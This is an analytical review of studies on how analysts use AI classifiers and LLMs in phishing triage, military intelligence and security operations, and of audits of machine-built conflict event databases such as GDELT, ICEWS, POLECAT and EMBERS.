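In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), who works for Microsoft, tested the company's phishing triage agent with professionals. Many companies ask employees to report emails that look like phishing, an attempt to trick people into giving away passwords or money. Most of the reported emails turn out to be harmless. The agent reads each one, gives a verdict and writes a short justification.

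In the trial, 167 security analysts each sorted 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. A control group worked without AI on emails in random order. A second group saw the agent's verdicts and justifications, with the emails it had classified as malicious coming first. Bono told this group that about 80% of the "malicious" verdicts and 95% of the "not malicious" ones were correct. A third group saw the emails in the same order as the second but heard nothing about AI.

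The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails from which Bono built the queues, so he planted two in each queue. The agent appeared to have cleared one malicious email and flagged one harmless one. Each false verdict came with a plausible justification taken from another email.

| Type of email | Called malicious, with the agent | Called malicious, control |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, agent right | 88% | 82% |
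| Malicious, agent wrong | 54% | 83% |
| Harmless, agent right | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless, agent wrong | 54% | 48% |

Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed 46% of the malicious emails that it had wrongly cleared, compared with 17% in the control group. That is strong evidence of automation bias among professionals, though the groups also saw the emails in a different order. There was no significant difference on the harmless emails that the agent had wrongly condemned. Analysts with the agent also spent longer on malicious emails, 2.8 minutes instead of 1.9. (The paper gives these times in seconds, but they match its total for the whole queue only if they are minutes.)

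The percentages in the table imply that analysts with the agent found about 81% of all the malicious emails in their queues, against 82% in the control group, and wrongly reported about three harmless ones instead of seven. But they missed more of the emails that the agent had also missed, so they were no longer an independent check on it. If the agent misses 20% of malicious emails, an analyst who has seen its verdict will also miss 46% of those, so about 9% get past both. If the analyst hasn't seen the verdict, only about 3% would.

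The analysts were also fairly sensible to go along with the agent. An email with a "not malicious" verdict had a 5% chance of being malicious. If an analyst read it and thought it looked malicious, as the control group did with 83% of the planted misses and 35% of the ordinary harmless emails, the chance rose to about 11% by Bayes' rule. Bono's payment scheme gave four points for correctly identifying a malicious email and one for a harmless one, so calling an email malicious made sense only if the chance was above 20%. A team for which a miss is 200 times as bad as a false alarm should want its analysts to behave differently, and may have to change what it rewards.

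### Closing the rest without review

Bono concludes that analysts should not review the emails that the agent clears, because they mostly agree with it. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, of which 120 are malicious, and the agent has 80% recall and 80% precision. It clears 880 emails, including 24 malicious ones. At the rates seen in the trial, analysts who reviewed all 880 would find about 13 of the 24, but they would take about 26 hours and wrongly report about 120 harmless emails. Two hours of work for each extra phishing email may be worthwhile for a company that expects a serious attack, but not for an ordinary one.

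In the trial's best-known result, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. This figure assumes that nobody reviews the cleared emails and that the agent is always right, as it was on the original 93 emails. If the agent has 80% precision and recall, and 20% of emails are malicious, analysts find 3.1 times as many per minute.

Bono also compared the second and third groups to estimate where the gain came from. Between 78% and 87% came from not having to review the cleared emails, and the other 13% to 22% came from the verdicts and justifications.

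It is less certain whether this arrangement lets more attacks through. Average recall was 70% with the imperfect agent and 79% in the control group. The difference was not significant after Bono adjusted for experience, but a trial of this size could easily fail to detect a loss of several percentage points.

### Soldiers and fifty news articles

The experiment closest to everyday OSINT work comes from the University of the Bundeswehr Munich. For *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (2025), Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues gave 29 soldiers half an hour to analyse 50 news articles about the 2017 poison gas attack on Khan Shaykhun in Syria. All the articles contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas", but about a third were unrelated to the attack and another third mentioned it only in passing. The sources also disagreed about the cause. Western governments blamed a Syrian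 air strike with sarin, while Syria, Russia and Iran said that conventional bombs had hit a rebel store of gas.

Fourteen of the soldiers had software with an LLM that summarised the articles, answered questions and linked its answers to the articles. It also marked names, places and dates. The other 15 had the same software with only a keyword search. Seven experienced military analysts did the same work without the AI functions or a time limit, and the researchers treated their answers as correct.

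The soldiers with AI scored 18.2 points on average, against 11.5 for the others. The gain was clearest on short factual questions, such as who controlled the town. The soldiers with AI also scored higher on questions that needed an argument, but the differences were too small to rule out chance. Nitzl and colleagues conclude that the benefit shrinks as information becomes more ambiguous. That is plausible, but 29 people are too few to show it, and some of the harder questions came late in the test, when many participants had run out of time.

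In the second part, the soldiers judged how likely various statements were to be true. Overall, those with AI came somewhat closer to the experts' judgements, though the difference was only just statistically significant. They were no more confident in their own judgements than those without it.

*The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), published in the CIA's journal, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight. In Munich, though, better answers did not bring greater confidence, perhaps because everyone knew how many articles they had left unread. The soldiers could also see some of the software's mistakes. Three stopped using its name labels to find articles after it made errors such as classifying people as places.

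One of the four researchers works for Aleph Alpha, a German AI company. The test also measured search and reading on 50 articles that someone had already chosen. In real work, a tool would have to find those articles among thousands.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a study in which 18 security analysts used LLMs to summarise 50 real incidents. Fully automatic summaries often left out critical details or contained errors, while summaries that analysts and the LLM wrote together could save effort and were easier to read.

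When analysts choose how to use LLMs, they seem to use them mainly for smaller jobs. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a research survey, summarises a ten-month study of 45 analysts who sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4. The analysts most often wanted to understand a computer command (31% of queries), and another 22% of queries were about writing or editing text. An analyst can often check such answers quickly. But the study covered a single organisation, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

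### Correct alarms that nobody needs

These experiments treat each alarm as either true or false. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) report in *99% False Positives* that analysts make a further distinction. The researchers surveyed 20 people working in security operations centres, the teams that monitor organisations' networks, and then interviewed 21 people at seven such centres, mostly in Britain.

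The title comes from one analyst, who said that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives" and that the team still had to look at them. The figure was an impression, not a measurement. In the survey, one respondent said that one in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another reported 50 legitimate alerts in 200. Fourteen of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools often produced false positives.

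In the interviews, most of these alarms turned out to be "benign triggers", meaning that the tool had correctly detected what it was designed to detect, but the cause was legitimate. One rule looked for outdated versions of Java and found them constantly, because many companies knowingly run old versions. Other rules were crude. A company that seems to have sold folding tables set off an alarm with each sale, because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use.

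This helps to explain why a 2019 study by Kokulu and colleagues found that security staff did not consider false positives a major problem. A tool has few false positives if analysts count benign triggers as correct alarms, but many if they count every alarm that wasn't worth opening. Similarly, a classifier that flags an article about last year's substation fire has labelled it correctly, even though the article is no use to the team.

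Analysts could not recognise benign triggers from the alarm alone. One team spent time on a surge in unfamiliar network traffic before learning that somebody had installed a new security tool without telling them. Another analyst learned to check a customer's working week after a lack of traffic on a Friday misled the team. Nobody had recorded these facts, so a model could not have used them.

Fear of blame also lengthened the queue. Analysts who monitored networks for outside customers tended to pass on anything suspicious, because a missed attack could make them look incompetent or lead to fines. One of Layman and Roden's volunteers faced no such pressure but also escalated many doubtful alarms, so that no threat would go unnoticed. When reviewers pass on most flags, someone else has to do the work of checking them.

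Ignoring alarms can be far more expensive. Alahmadi and colleagues describe the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target. Target's new detection software flagged the thieves' malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm on to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action.

The interviews are mostly about software that applies fixed rules. Only two of the 20 survey respondents used machine learning tools, so the study is better evidence about what reviewers need than about how well current models meet those needs.

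### From a score to a sentence in a report

An analyst who accepts a flag still has to explain it to somebody else. *AI and Expertise*, an article in the CIA's journal by a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as a form of delegation. Decision-makers can't watch a foreign government's meetings or inspect its missiles, so they rely on an intelligence service to gather information and make sense of it. An analyst who uses a classifier in turn delegates some of that work to it, but remains responsible to the reader for the result.

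Standards for intelligence reports are meant to let the reader judge that result. NATO's standards, which Nitzl and colleagues reproduce, require analysts to state how probable an event is and, separately, how confident they are in that judgement, given the information behind it. "Likely" means a probability of 60% to 90%, and "highly likely" means more than 90%. High confidence requires good information from several kinds of collection, while low confidence means that the information is fragmentary or its source doubtful.

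Suppose the classifier gives the article about the Polish substation a score of 0.87. At best, this means that 87% of articles with this score belong to the category "attack on energy infrastructure". The article may belong there because a neighbour told a reporter that the fire looked like arson, and the neighbour may be wrong. The score is therefore not the probability that someone attacked the substation, even though it falls within NATO's range for "likely".

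The score also does not support the statement of confidence, because forty copies of the same news agency story could all score 0.87 and still be one source. The analyst cannot cite the classifier as the source for the fire either, since it processes only the article's text. The ODNI standard on citing public information concerns where the information came from, which here is a local news site.

A usable sentence might therefore be "The fire was likely deliberate, but confidence is low because the only source is one local report and the fire service has not commented." The classifier only flagged the article for a person who could write that assessment.

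Sometimes the model's output is itself the evidence, as when software classifies a gap in a ship's signals as deliberate and no other source can confirm it. The analyst then needs a measured error rate. For the fishing vessels that Welch and colleagues studied, the analyst could report that 86% of the gaps flagged in a test were deliberate. The analyst should also say how closely the ship in question resembles those in the test.

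People aren't always good at explaining their decisions either. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed 12 analysts at a European security operations centre six cases from the centre's own records. The analysts had their usual tools, without AI, and about five minutes per case. They decided correctly in 60 of 72 instances, but correctly explained only 22 of those decisions.

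In one case, developers' ordinary activity had set off alarms. Eleven analysts correctly called it a false alarm, but only one could say why. Some admitted that the activity just felt normal. Analysts often complained that information was missing when it was available in the logs or the centre's equipment database.

Calling every case a false alarm would have scored 48 out of 72, which makes the score of 60 less impressive. The correct answers weren't entirely settled either. One case, a stream of routine Windows traffic, is counted as a false alarm in the results but described as "a true alarm" in a footnote, because the machine that sent it should never have sent such traffic.

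An analyst who can't immediately explain a decision can go back to the evidence and look for the reason, but this is much harder if the team keeps only the classifier's score. The team should at least store the text as the classifier received it, the model version and the threshold in use, so that someone can later reconstruct why the article reached the queue.

### Do explanations help?

Analysts often ask for explanations. Those interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues disliked closed commercial tools that raised an alarm with a one-sentence description, and one said it was hard to have "high respect" for an alarm that gave no usable reason. According to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*, the Alan Turing Institute's report on human-machine teaming in intelligence analysis found that technical explanations of machine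 learning tend to focus on mathematics, while how an analyst handles the output depends heavily on the context of the work. For example, an accurate list of word weights may not help an analyst decide whether to spend an hour on an article.

Demand for explanations is much stronger than the evidence that they improve decisions. Matzen and colleagues cite studies in which users ignored explanations, and others in which explanations led users to trust a model too much. In Bono's trial, verdicts and justifications together made analysts faster and reduced their false alarms, but analysts also accepted many false verdicts that came with a plausible justification. The trial can't separate the effect of the justifications from that of the verdicts.

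An explanation probably helps most when the reader can check it against the source in a few seconds. If the software highlights the sentence "police found a cut fence", an analyst can check that the article says this and judge whether it matters. A statement that the article "shows signs of sabotage" is no easier to check than the score.

Even good highlighting does little to help analysts find items the model missed. A model usually flags an article because of a particular passage, which can be highlighted, but a rejected article may have no such passage. To check the rejection, the analyst has to read the whole article, just as Sandia's participants had to search the whole picture when there was no box.

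Matzen and colleagues suggest that a system could also mark uncertain targets, since people check a marked item more reliably than they find an unmarked one. But Layman and Roden's results show that extra false alarms take time. The suggestion is therefore better suited to tasks where a reviewer can dismiss a flag in seconds, such as checking a box on a satellite image, than to tasks where each flag leads to hours of research.

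### Showing how sure the model is

Displaying a confidence score may help analysts decide when to rely on a model, and people do respond to such information. Layman and Roden describe experiments in which operators who were told that an alarm system was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time obeyed roughly that percentage of its alarms. When operators could not check the alarms, they tended to obey all or none of them. Matzen and colleagues cite evidence that people follow a model more often when it displays a high confidence score.

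A display that people follow is useful only if its numbers are right. The Jev tests showed that a model can be most overconfident on the tasks where it makes the most mistakes. An analyst who sees 0.95 next to a wrong answer may do worse than one who sees no number. There is little direct evidence from intelligence or security work. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few studies have measured how different displays affect analysts' decisions, particularly when a miss is much more harmful than a false alarm.

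Until there are more studies, a team could replace the raw score with its own past results, such as "40 of the last 100 articles with similar scores were relevant". Reviewers already produce the labels needed for this. The statement is easier to understand than a score of 0.87 and reflects the team's base rate, though it will lag behind a sudden change in the material.

Ellison (2026), in *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, also argues for training analysts about AI. Sandia's mixed results with warnings suggest that this training should include practice on the model's actual mistakes, because knowing that a model can miss things didn't enable people to find what it had missed.

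A team can also measure its own automation bias by copying Bono's method. It would give low scores to articles it already knows are relevant and mix them into the material that analysts review. If analysts overlooked 11 of 24, their miss rate would be close to the 46% in Bono's trial. The team should also test another 24 relevant articles without showing scores, because analysts may overlook some articles even without a low score.

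## Audits of event databases built from news

Analysts who study conflict often need counts, such as the number of protests in a country each week. Reading every relevant article would take too long, so software turns the news into a database of events with little or no human review. Mistakes that a reviewer would catch therefore stay in the data. Several research groups have checked these databases against the original articles or against hand-coded events.

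### From a sentence to a record

An event record lists who did what to whom, when, and where. Many databases sort the actions using CAMEO (Conflict and Mediation Event Observations), a scheme with 20 main categories, including protest. Each action also gets a score on the Goldstein scale, from −10 for the most hostile to +10 for the most cooperative.

Suppose a news agency publishes this sentence on Thursday, 14 May 2026: "WARSAW – Farmers blocked the Medyka border crossing on Tuesday in protest at the agriculture ministry, three months after a similar blockade in Dorohusk."

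| Field | Correct record | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Polish farmers | No record, if "farmers" is not in the dictionary |
| Action | Protest | Military blockade |
| Recipient | Polish government | No recipient |
| Date | 12 May | 14 May, the date of publication |
| Place | Medyka | Warsaw, from the start of the article |

When a news sentence about a protest on 14 May also mentions the Dorohusk blockade in February, software that dates every event by publication will record the blockade as a second protest on 14 May. If forty outlets carry the sentence and nothing removes the copies, the database gains eighty records, although only one new protest took place.

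### Dictionaries, classifiers and LLMs

Older software looks up phrases in a dictionary of actions and a dictionary of actors. *Creating Custom Event Data Without Dictionaries* (Halterman, Schrodt and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "threw weight behind", which a dictionary might list as diplomatic cooperation. The software recognises only phrases that somebody has entered. Researchers worked on the CAMEO action dictionaries from 1993 to 2016, and the public version still had no phrase for carrying out a roadside bombing. Translating 9,000 of its entries into Arabic took a team of 15 students 750 hours.

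Dictionaries also handle context badly. "Rolled into town" means one thing after "an aid convoy" and quite another after "an armored column".

Halterman and colleagues used trained classifiers to build a newer database, POLECAT. A smaller version of BERT scores each article for each type of event. Another model then finds the actor, recipient and place by answering questions such as "Where was the demonstration held?" Other software links people to their Wikipedia pages and places to a world gazetteer, and converts phrases such as "last November" into dates. Because the classifier processes each article as a whole, it is less likely to record an event twice when two sentences describe it.

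The question-answering model had an F1 score of 0.91 for finding the words that name a place. Putting the event on the map was harder, and in a test on short descriptions of political violence in Pakistan, the software assigned only about 60% of 10,980 events to the correct province, judging by the counts in the paper. Some descriptions may have contained too little information about the place.

LLMs can work from a codebook, the written rules for each category. These rules may require different labels for signing a treaty, promising to sign it and refusing to sign it. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026) found that more detailed codebooks substantially improved how well open-source LLMs assigned detailed categories. The paper also swapped the definitions of some labels to test whether the models followed the written definitions or the labels' familiar meanings. A model that relies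 on familiar meanings could do well on "protest" and still misapply a category that a team has defined in its own way.

### The 2016 audit

The two best-known databases of this kind are the Global Database of Events, Language and Tone (GDELT) and the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS). Predictive Heuristics' *GDELT and ICEWS, a short comparison* (2013) describes ICEWS as a system to help US policy analysts predict international crises. Lockheed Martin maintained ICEWS, and Kalev Leetaru built GDELT at Georgetown University.

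In *Growing pains for global monitoring of societal events* (2016), Wang, Kennedy and colleagues first tested whether the databases agreed with each other. They compared the databases' counts of protests in Latin America with the Gold Standard Report, which analysts at the nonprofit MITRE Corporation coded by hand from newswires. The average correlation with the hand-coded counts was 0.22 for GDELT and 0.23 for ICEWS, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The correlation between GDELT and ICEWS was only 0.32. Agreement was higher for weekly and monthly counts, and when protests increased sharply, as in Venezuela in early 2014.

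Low correlations show that the databases disagree but not which one is wrong, so the researchers followed GDELT's links to its source articles.

| Step | GDELT protest records |
|---|---|
| Recorded between April 2013 and 2 July 2014 | 431,549 |
| Had a valid link | 344,481 |
| Passed filters for keywords, dates and duplicates | 113,932 |
| Described an actual protest | about 56,400 (49.5%) |

A machine-learning classifier made the final decision, and people who coded 1,000 records got roughly the same result. The rejected records included planned protests and articles that used the word "protest" in another sense. In *Study*, a Northeastern University news story, Singer quotes David Lazer, one of the researchers, who gives the example of a political candidate "protesting" a rival's comments.

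In the best-known result, only 21% of GDELT's valid links led to a true protest. The counts in the table give about 16%, perhaps because several records can share a link.

Duplicate records lower both percentages even when they are correct, so neither is GDELT's precision. If GDELT correctly records the same march ten times from ten articles, its precision is 100%, but an analyst who uses the records to count protests gets ten instead of one.

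ICEWS did better, with about 80% of the records that passed the keyword filter being about protests. It also contained duplicates, which made up less than 20% of its records. Wang and colleagues found similar problems in the other 19 categories of both databases.

### Replies and later versions

Before the audit, Beieler (2013) defended GDELT in *Noise in GDELT*, accepting that the database was messy and might have many false positives but arguing that it probably missed fewer real events than its competitors. That trade-off could be worthwhile for early warning.

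Later evidence gives this argument some support. Fan (2026), in *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth*, checked several databases against 2,038 documented developments between countries, such as wars, sanctions and alliances. GDELT recorded an event in the expected direction, hostile or cooperative, for 97% of them, compared with 87% for ICEWS. But GDELT typically had about 290 records for the two countries that year, while ICEWS had 34. At least one GDELT record was therefore likely to match the expected direction even if GDELT had missed the development itself.

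Neither database was designed to remove duplicates. Wang and colleagues note that people have sometimes used the number of reports to measure an event's importance. That is reasonable for some purposes, but the duplicates make the records a poor count of events.

Outsiders also had trouble checking the data. Weller and McCubbins (2014), in *Raining on the Parade*, report that some of GDELT's major participants had publicly cut ties with it. According to Wang and colleagues, scholars left over a dispute about the use of source material. Copyright still prevents most projects from sharing the articles they process, and about a fifth of the GDELT records in the audit had no valid link.

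POLECAT is meant to replace ICEWS. Its designers include Philip Schrodt, who helped present GDELT in 2013. POLECAT extracts the date of each event and doesn't code each sentence separately, which addresses two of the problems in the farmers' example. But Halterman and colleagues trained its classifiers on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, although no category makes up half of the news. The classifiers found too many events, so the team raised the threshold and used keywords to remove some of the labels.

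*Measurement of event data from text* (2025) criticises POLECAT's reliance on machine translation, which loses the most information in languages with little training data. It also points out that new political actors may not have a Wikipedia page yet.

Researchers can also clean an existing database themselves. *Lifting the Veil on the Use of Big Data News Repositories* describes an attempt to extract seven years of protests in six European countries from GDELT. GDELT is free, but the project needed extra data, large-scale translation, trained classifiers and human coding, which made it expensive.

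### What Phoenix missed in Nigeria

The 2016 audit covers false records in much more detail than missing ones. A 2018 comparison by Althaus, Peyton and Shalmon, summarised by Halterman and colleagues, examined missing records in Phoenix, another dictionary-based database. It compared Phoenix with human-coded data on six types of protest and violence in Nigeria. For five of these types, Phoenix contained between 0% and 30% of the events that human coders had found.

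Many of the misses occurred because the dictionary had no suitable phrases. These errors are hard to notice in daily use, because a low count of bombings could mean either that the country is peaceful or that the software can't recognise a bombing. Comparisons between categories can also mislead. If the software finds 30% of riots and 5% of kidnappings, a country with equal numbers of both will appear to have six times as many riots as kidnappings.

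Halterman and colleagues had no large, fully coded set of articles for measuring POLECAT's recall, and they say the rate of missed events is unknown even for ICEWS.

### Forecasting protests with EMBERS

Researchers at Virginia Tech led EMBERS, a system that forecast protests before newspapers reported them. It began operating in 2012 with funding from IARPA. Its sources included news, blogs, Twitter, food prices, exchange rates, and records from GDELT and ICEWS. *EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) describes its results in ten Latin American countries.

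EMBERS sent each forecast to IARPA and MITRE in advance, and people outside the project scored it against the Gold Standard Report. Scoring forecasts this way gives stronger evidence than a test on past data, where developers may adjust a system to fit events they already know about.

A forecast gave a date, a city, the section of the population involved and the type of event, and each part could earn one point. In the paper's example, EMBERS predicted that people in education would protest peacefully over wages in the Brazilian city of Curitiba on 10 March 2013. The forecast was matched with a peaceful protest over housing, also by people in education, on 8 March in Matinhos, 84.5 kilometres away.

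- Population: correct, 1 point.
- Type: civil unrest and non-violence were right but the cause was wrong, 0.66.
- Date: 1 − 2/7 = 0.71.
- Place: 1 − 84.5/300 = 0.72.

The total is 3.09 out of 4. A date error of a week or more, or a distance of at least 300 kilometres, would have scored zero for that part.

To measure precision and recall, the scorers matched forecasts to events, choosing the pairing that gave the best quality scores. Unmatched forecasts lowered precision, and unmatched events lowered recall.

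| Average result | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 | Target for month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time (days) | 3.9 | 7.5 | 9.8 | 7 |
| Quality (out of 4) | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Precision | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

These are good results, but the precision of 0.87 can include forecasts with some wrong details, such as the one for Curitiba. Lead time runs from the forecast to the first news report, so a forecast that arrives after a protest but before the report still has a positive lead time. The Curitiba forecast arrived on 3 March, five days before the protest, but its lead time was six days because the first report appeared on 9 March.

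Protests are also common in these countries, which together have hundreds a month. A simple model that extrapolated from the previous three months produced roughly half as many perfect forecasts as EMBERS did in 2013. EMBERS had a clearer advantage in 13 cases where a country had far more protests in a month than its recent history suggested, consistently anticipating more of these protests than the simple model did.

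EMBERS owed much of its success to finding announcements of protests. During Brazil's huge protests of June 2013, about 68% of its forecasts came from a component that searches for calls to protest and identifies the planned time and place. It captured the growth and spread of those protests but missed their start, which followed a small rise in bus fares.

Two later failures occurred because EMBERS did not recognise references to dates. In early 2015 the team replaced the software that interprets dates and made its Portuguese rules by translating the Spanish ones. The new rules could not interpret "catorze dias" (fourteen days), so EMBERS missed the sudden growth of protests in Brazil that March. In Mexico, protesters advertised a demonstration on 1 December 2014 with the hashtag #1Dmx, which the system did not recognise as a date. EMBERS had predicted a nationwide event that day but not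 the cities, so it greatly underestimated the number of protests.

Muthiah and colleagues think planned and regularly repeated protests are the easiest to forecast. When public anger is well known but nobody has called a protest, the system would have to predict which incident will set one off. They doubt any system can forecast the start of truly unforeseen events, such as the rapid rise of the Islamic State, though it might track their growth.

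Analysts used the forecasts in two ways. Some wanted high recall and did their own filtering, while others worked on one country or research question and wanted high precision. The choice of sources affects this balance. When the team removed social media, precision rose by 79% and recall fell by 33%. (That test must have started from a lower precision than 0.87, which could not rise by 79%.)

### An LLM as the coder

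For Fan's database, an LLM with web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compiles the important events between two countries in a given year, whereas GDELT and ICEWS process a fixed stream of news. The LLM then assigns CAMEO categories and Goldstein scores. For the United States and Russia in 2022, it recorded six events, including military aid to Ukraine (−8.0) and a prisoner exchange (+7.0). The database has 373,020 events from 1960 to 2024, each involving at least one of 24 major nations.

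Six research assistants audited 200 cases, each covering a pair of countries in one year. Two assistants worked on each case, using the same codebook as the model but without seeing its output or using generative AI. They searched for events, scored them and locked their answers. Average yearly scores correlated at 0.80 between the human coders and the model, and at 0.76 between human coders.

The model therefore agreed with the coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other. With 200 cases, the difference between 0.80 and 0.76 could easily be due to chance. When a coder and the model had found the same event, the correlation between their scores was 0.92, which suggests that choosing the events caused more disagreement than scoring them. The coders found an average of 2.95 events per case, and the model found 4.28. In 28 of the 400 human assessments, the coder found no events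 where the model had found at least one. This may partly reflect the time limit of 75 minutes per case.

The coders then checked the model's events and found that three of the 856 were fabricated, including a visit to Angola by the US secretary of state. At that rate, the whole database would contain about 1,300 fabricated events. After this review, the correlation for the yearly scores rose to 0.89. By then the coders and the model were scoring largely the same events, and automation bias may also have shifted some of the coders' judgements towards the model's.

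The sample contained only years with at least one event recorded by the model, so the audit could not detect years that the model wrongly left empty. Even in the 2020s, about 20% of the combinations had no recorded event. Fan acknowledges that the audit is less informative about the accuracy of the full database.

A separate test gives some evidence of how often the database misses events. Of 4,670 documented developments, 97.6% had a database entry for some event between the two countries at around the right time, and 82.6% had an entry for an event of the expected type. Even an event of the expected type could be a related event rather than the documented one.

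Wars, sanctions and state visits usually appear in many sources, but a fire at a substation in a small Polish town might appear in only one. Good results on diplomacy therefore don't show that an LLM could compile a reliable list of local sabotage.

### Keeping a human reader

In Count Love, a project that counts protests in the United States, software did the searching and sorting while two people made every final decision about an event. Leung and Perkins (2021) report in *Counting Protests in News Articles* that they processed 138,826 articles this way in four years and recorded 42,347 protests.

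Each night their software visited 3,410 local news sources and collected articles whose links contained words such as "march" or "rally". It detected copies and placed similar articles next to each other, which helped the reviewers notice when two described the same protest. A classifier then scored each article, and the reviewers could reject the lowest-scoring ones from the title alone. Fewer than 1.7% of articles about protests scored low enough to fall in this group. The reviewers read the other articles and decided what to record.

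Only 72,083 of the articles, or 52%, described a protest. One of the paper's examples of an irrelevant phrase is "Dow rallies 100 points". The reviewers spent a few seconds on a false alarm like this, but a fully automatic database could have recorded it as an event.

The software also suggested labels for each protest, but Leung and Perkins judged its precision and recall too low for automatic entry. The reviewers handled 99 articles a night on average and 1,296 on the busiest night. At two minutes each, that is about three hours on an average night and 43 on the busiest. Leung and Perkins used models much weaker than current LLMs, so a new project might need less human reading.

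The project's human readers could not make up for articles that the keyword search missed. The link to an article titled "Parents demand answers over school closure" might contain none of the keywords, even if the article described a protest.

*EMBERS AutoGSR*, by Saraf and Ramakrishnan, describes software that finds articles about civil unrest in several languages and codes the date, place, participants and cause of each event. The EMBERS team wanted to reduce the labour of compiling the answer key used to score its forecasts. If the forecasting system and the answer key rely on similar tools to process the same articles, they may share errors. Software that cannot interpret #1Dmx as a date, for example, could omit a protest from both, and the missed forecast would not lower the score.

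### Checking the human coders

All these audits treat some human decision as correct, yet Fan's coders often disagreed with each other. Halterman and colleagues say that well-trained human coders working at a sustained rate are 70% to 80% accurate. They also say that several widely used datasets contained systematic differences between individual coders or institutions that nobody noticed until later.

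Such mistakes can make a good classifier look poor. Suppose 50 of 1,000 articles are relevant, and a coder correctly labels 45 of them but also labels 19 irrelevant ones as relevant. The answer key then marks 64 articles as relevant. A perfect classifier would flag the 50 relevant articles, but only 45 of those would match the key. Its measured precision would be 90% (45/50) and its measured recall about 70% (45/64).

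Mistakes that the coders and the model share, such as treating every use of "blockade" as a military action, don't lower the score. A team should therefore have two people label a sample independently, then ask someone who knows the country to examine the cases where they differed and a few where they agreed. It should repeat this during the project in case the coders' standards change.

### Events that nobody reports

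Even perfect coding can capture only what the sources report. Lazer told Singer that an event missing from newspapers and similar outlets "will not appear in any of these databases", however important it is.

In a study of more than 3,100 protests in three Chinese megacities, Göbel and Steinhardt found that social media captured 115 times as many protests as English-language international news and 74 times as many as domestic news. The protests that other sources missed were often small and peaceful, so a database built only from international news would probably contain a larger share of violent protests than one built from social media. Social media coverage is also incomplete, and censorship affected posts about protests against the regime more than others.

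Changes in coverage can also create false trends. Suppose a country has 1,000 protests every year, and a database's sources report 200 of them one year and 300 the next because it added local newspapers. Recorded protests rise by 50% although the actual number stayed the same. Wang and colleagues found sudden increases in GDELT difficult to interpret for this reason, while ICEWS kept a more consistent set of sources. The problem is greater over longer periods, such as the four decades covered by the GDELT Project's *Mapping Global Protest Trends 1979-2019 Through One Billion News Articles* (2019).

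Coverage bias also affects the scoring of forecasts. If no newspaper reported a protest, the Gold Standard Report would not contain it. A correct EMBERS forecast of that protest could then count as a false alarm, and missing the protest would not lower EMBERS's recall. A team can look for such gaps by comparing its database with records that don't depend on journalists, such as police permits or hospital admissions, though governments may withhold these where protests are most dangerous.

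## Reports from investigations that used the tools

In an investigation, people have to act on what the tools flag, and a mistake can do anything from wasting two minutes of a reporter's time to starting a police inquiry. Two newsrooms have described how they searched public data for spy planes and bomb craters, and how they checked the results. Meta's reports of suspected child abuse and the NSA's SKYNET programme relied on private data, so outsiders know much less about how often those flags were right.

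### Planes that fly in circles

The FBI registers its surveillance planes to fictitious companies, so searching ownership records for the FBI's name doesn't reveal them. But most planes broadcast their position, and the website Flightradar24 collects the signals. BuzzFeed News (2016) used this data to follow planes that its reporters had already linked to the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. A year later, the reporters trained a classifier to find others.

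Columbia Journalism Review's *How BuzzFeed News revealed hidden spy planes in US airspace* (2017) explains how the reporters used signals that almost 20,000 planes transmitted between August and December 2015. For each plane, they calculated turning rates, speeds, altitudes, flight times and the area of a rectangle drawn around each flight path. They also included the plane's make and model and its squawk code, a four-digit number that it transmits.

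The classifier was a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts planes with a series of questions, such as whether a plane turns sharply for much of its flight and whether it stays below a certain altitude. The program trains each tree on a different random sample of the examples and lets it use only some of the features for each question, so that the trees don't all make the same mistakes. A plane's score is roughly the share of trees that classify it as a surveillance plane. Unlike an isolation forest, which splits the data at random, a random forest chooses the splits that best separate the labelled examples.

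The reporters trained a classifier on almost 100 known FBI and DHS planes and 500 planes picked at random. Turning rate was the most important feature, because surveillance planes often fly in tight circles.

Known surveillance planes made up about one in six training examples but were much rarer in the full data. If one in 200 of the remaining planes was a surveillance plane, a plane the model scored at 50% would have only about a 2.5% chance of being one after correction for the base rate, even if the model was well calibrated on its training data. The reporters sensibly treated the results as a list of candidates.

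Some candidates were easy to confirm. The top 20 included planes openly registered to the cities of Mesa and Phoenix, two California sheriffs and the Ohio State Highway Patrol. Others were clearly false matches, such as several skydiving planes, which also circle over a small area.

Two correct matches looked like mistakes. One aircraft's code identified it as a powered parachute, and the other's as a photographer's small drone. The reporters used the aircraft's locations and registration histories to work out that both were Air Force spy planes still transmitting codes from earlier civilian registrations. If they had checked only the current register, they would have rejected both matches.

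The reporters also used records unrelated to flight paths. Federal aviation documents showed that a company called Global Geo Mapping was a front for US Customs and Border Protection. The head of another company, SciFly, said its plane had been watching porpoises near San Francisco, but most of the circling was over land, and the marine centre involved said the dates didn't match. US Special Operations Command later confirmed that the flights supported naval training. This kind of check is strong because a skydiving plane that flies like a spy plane is unlikely to have similar paperwork.

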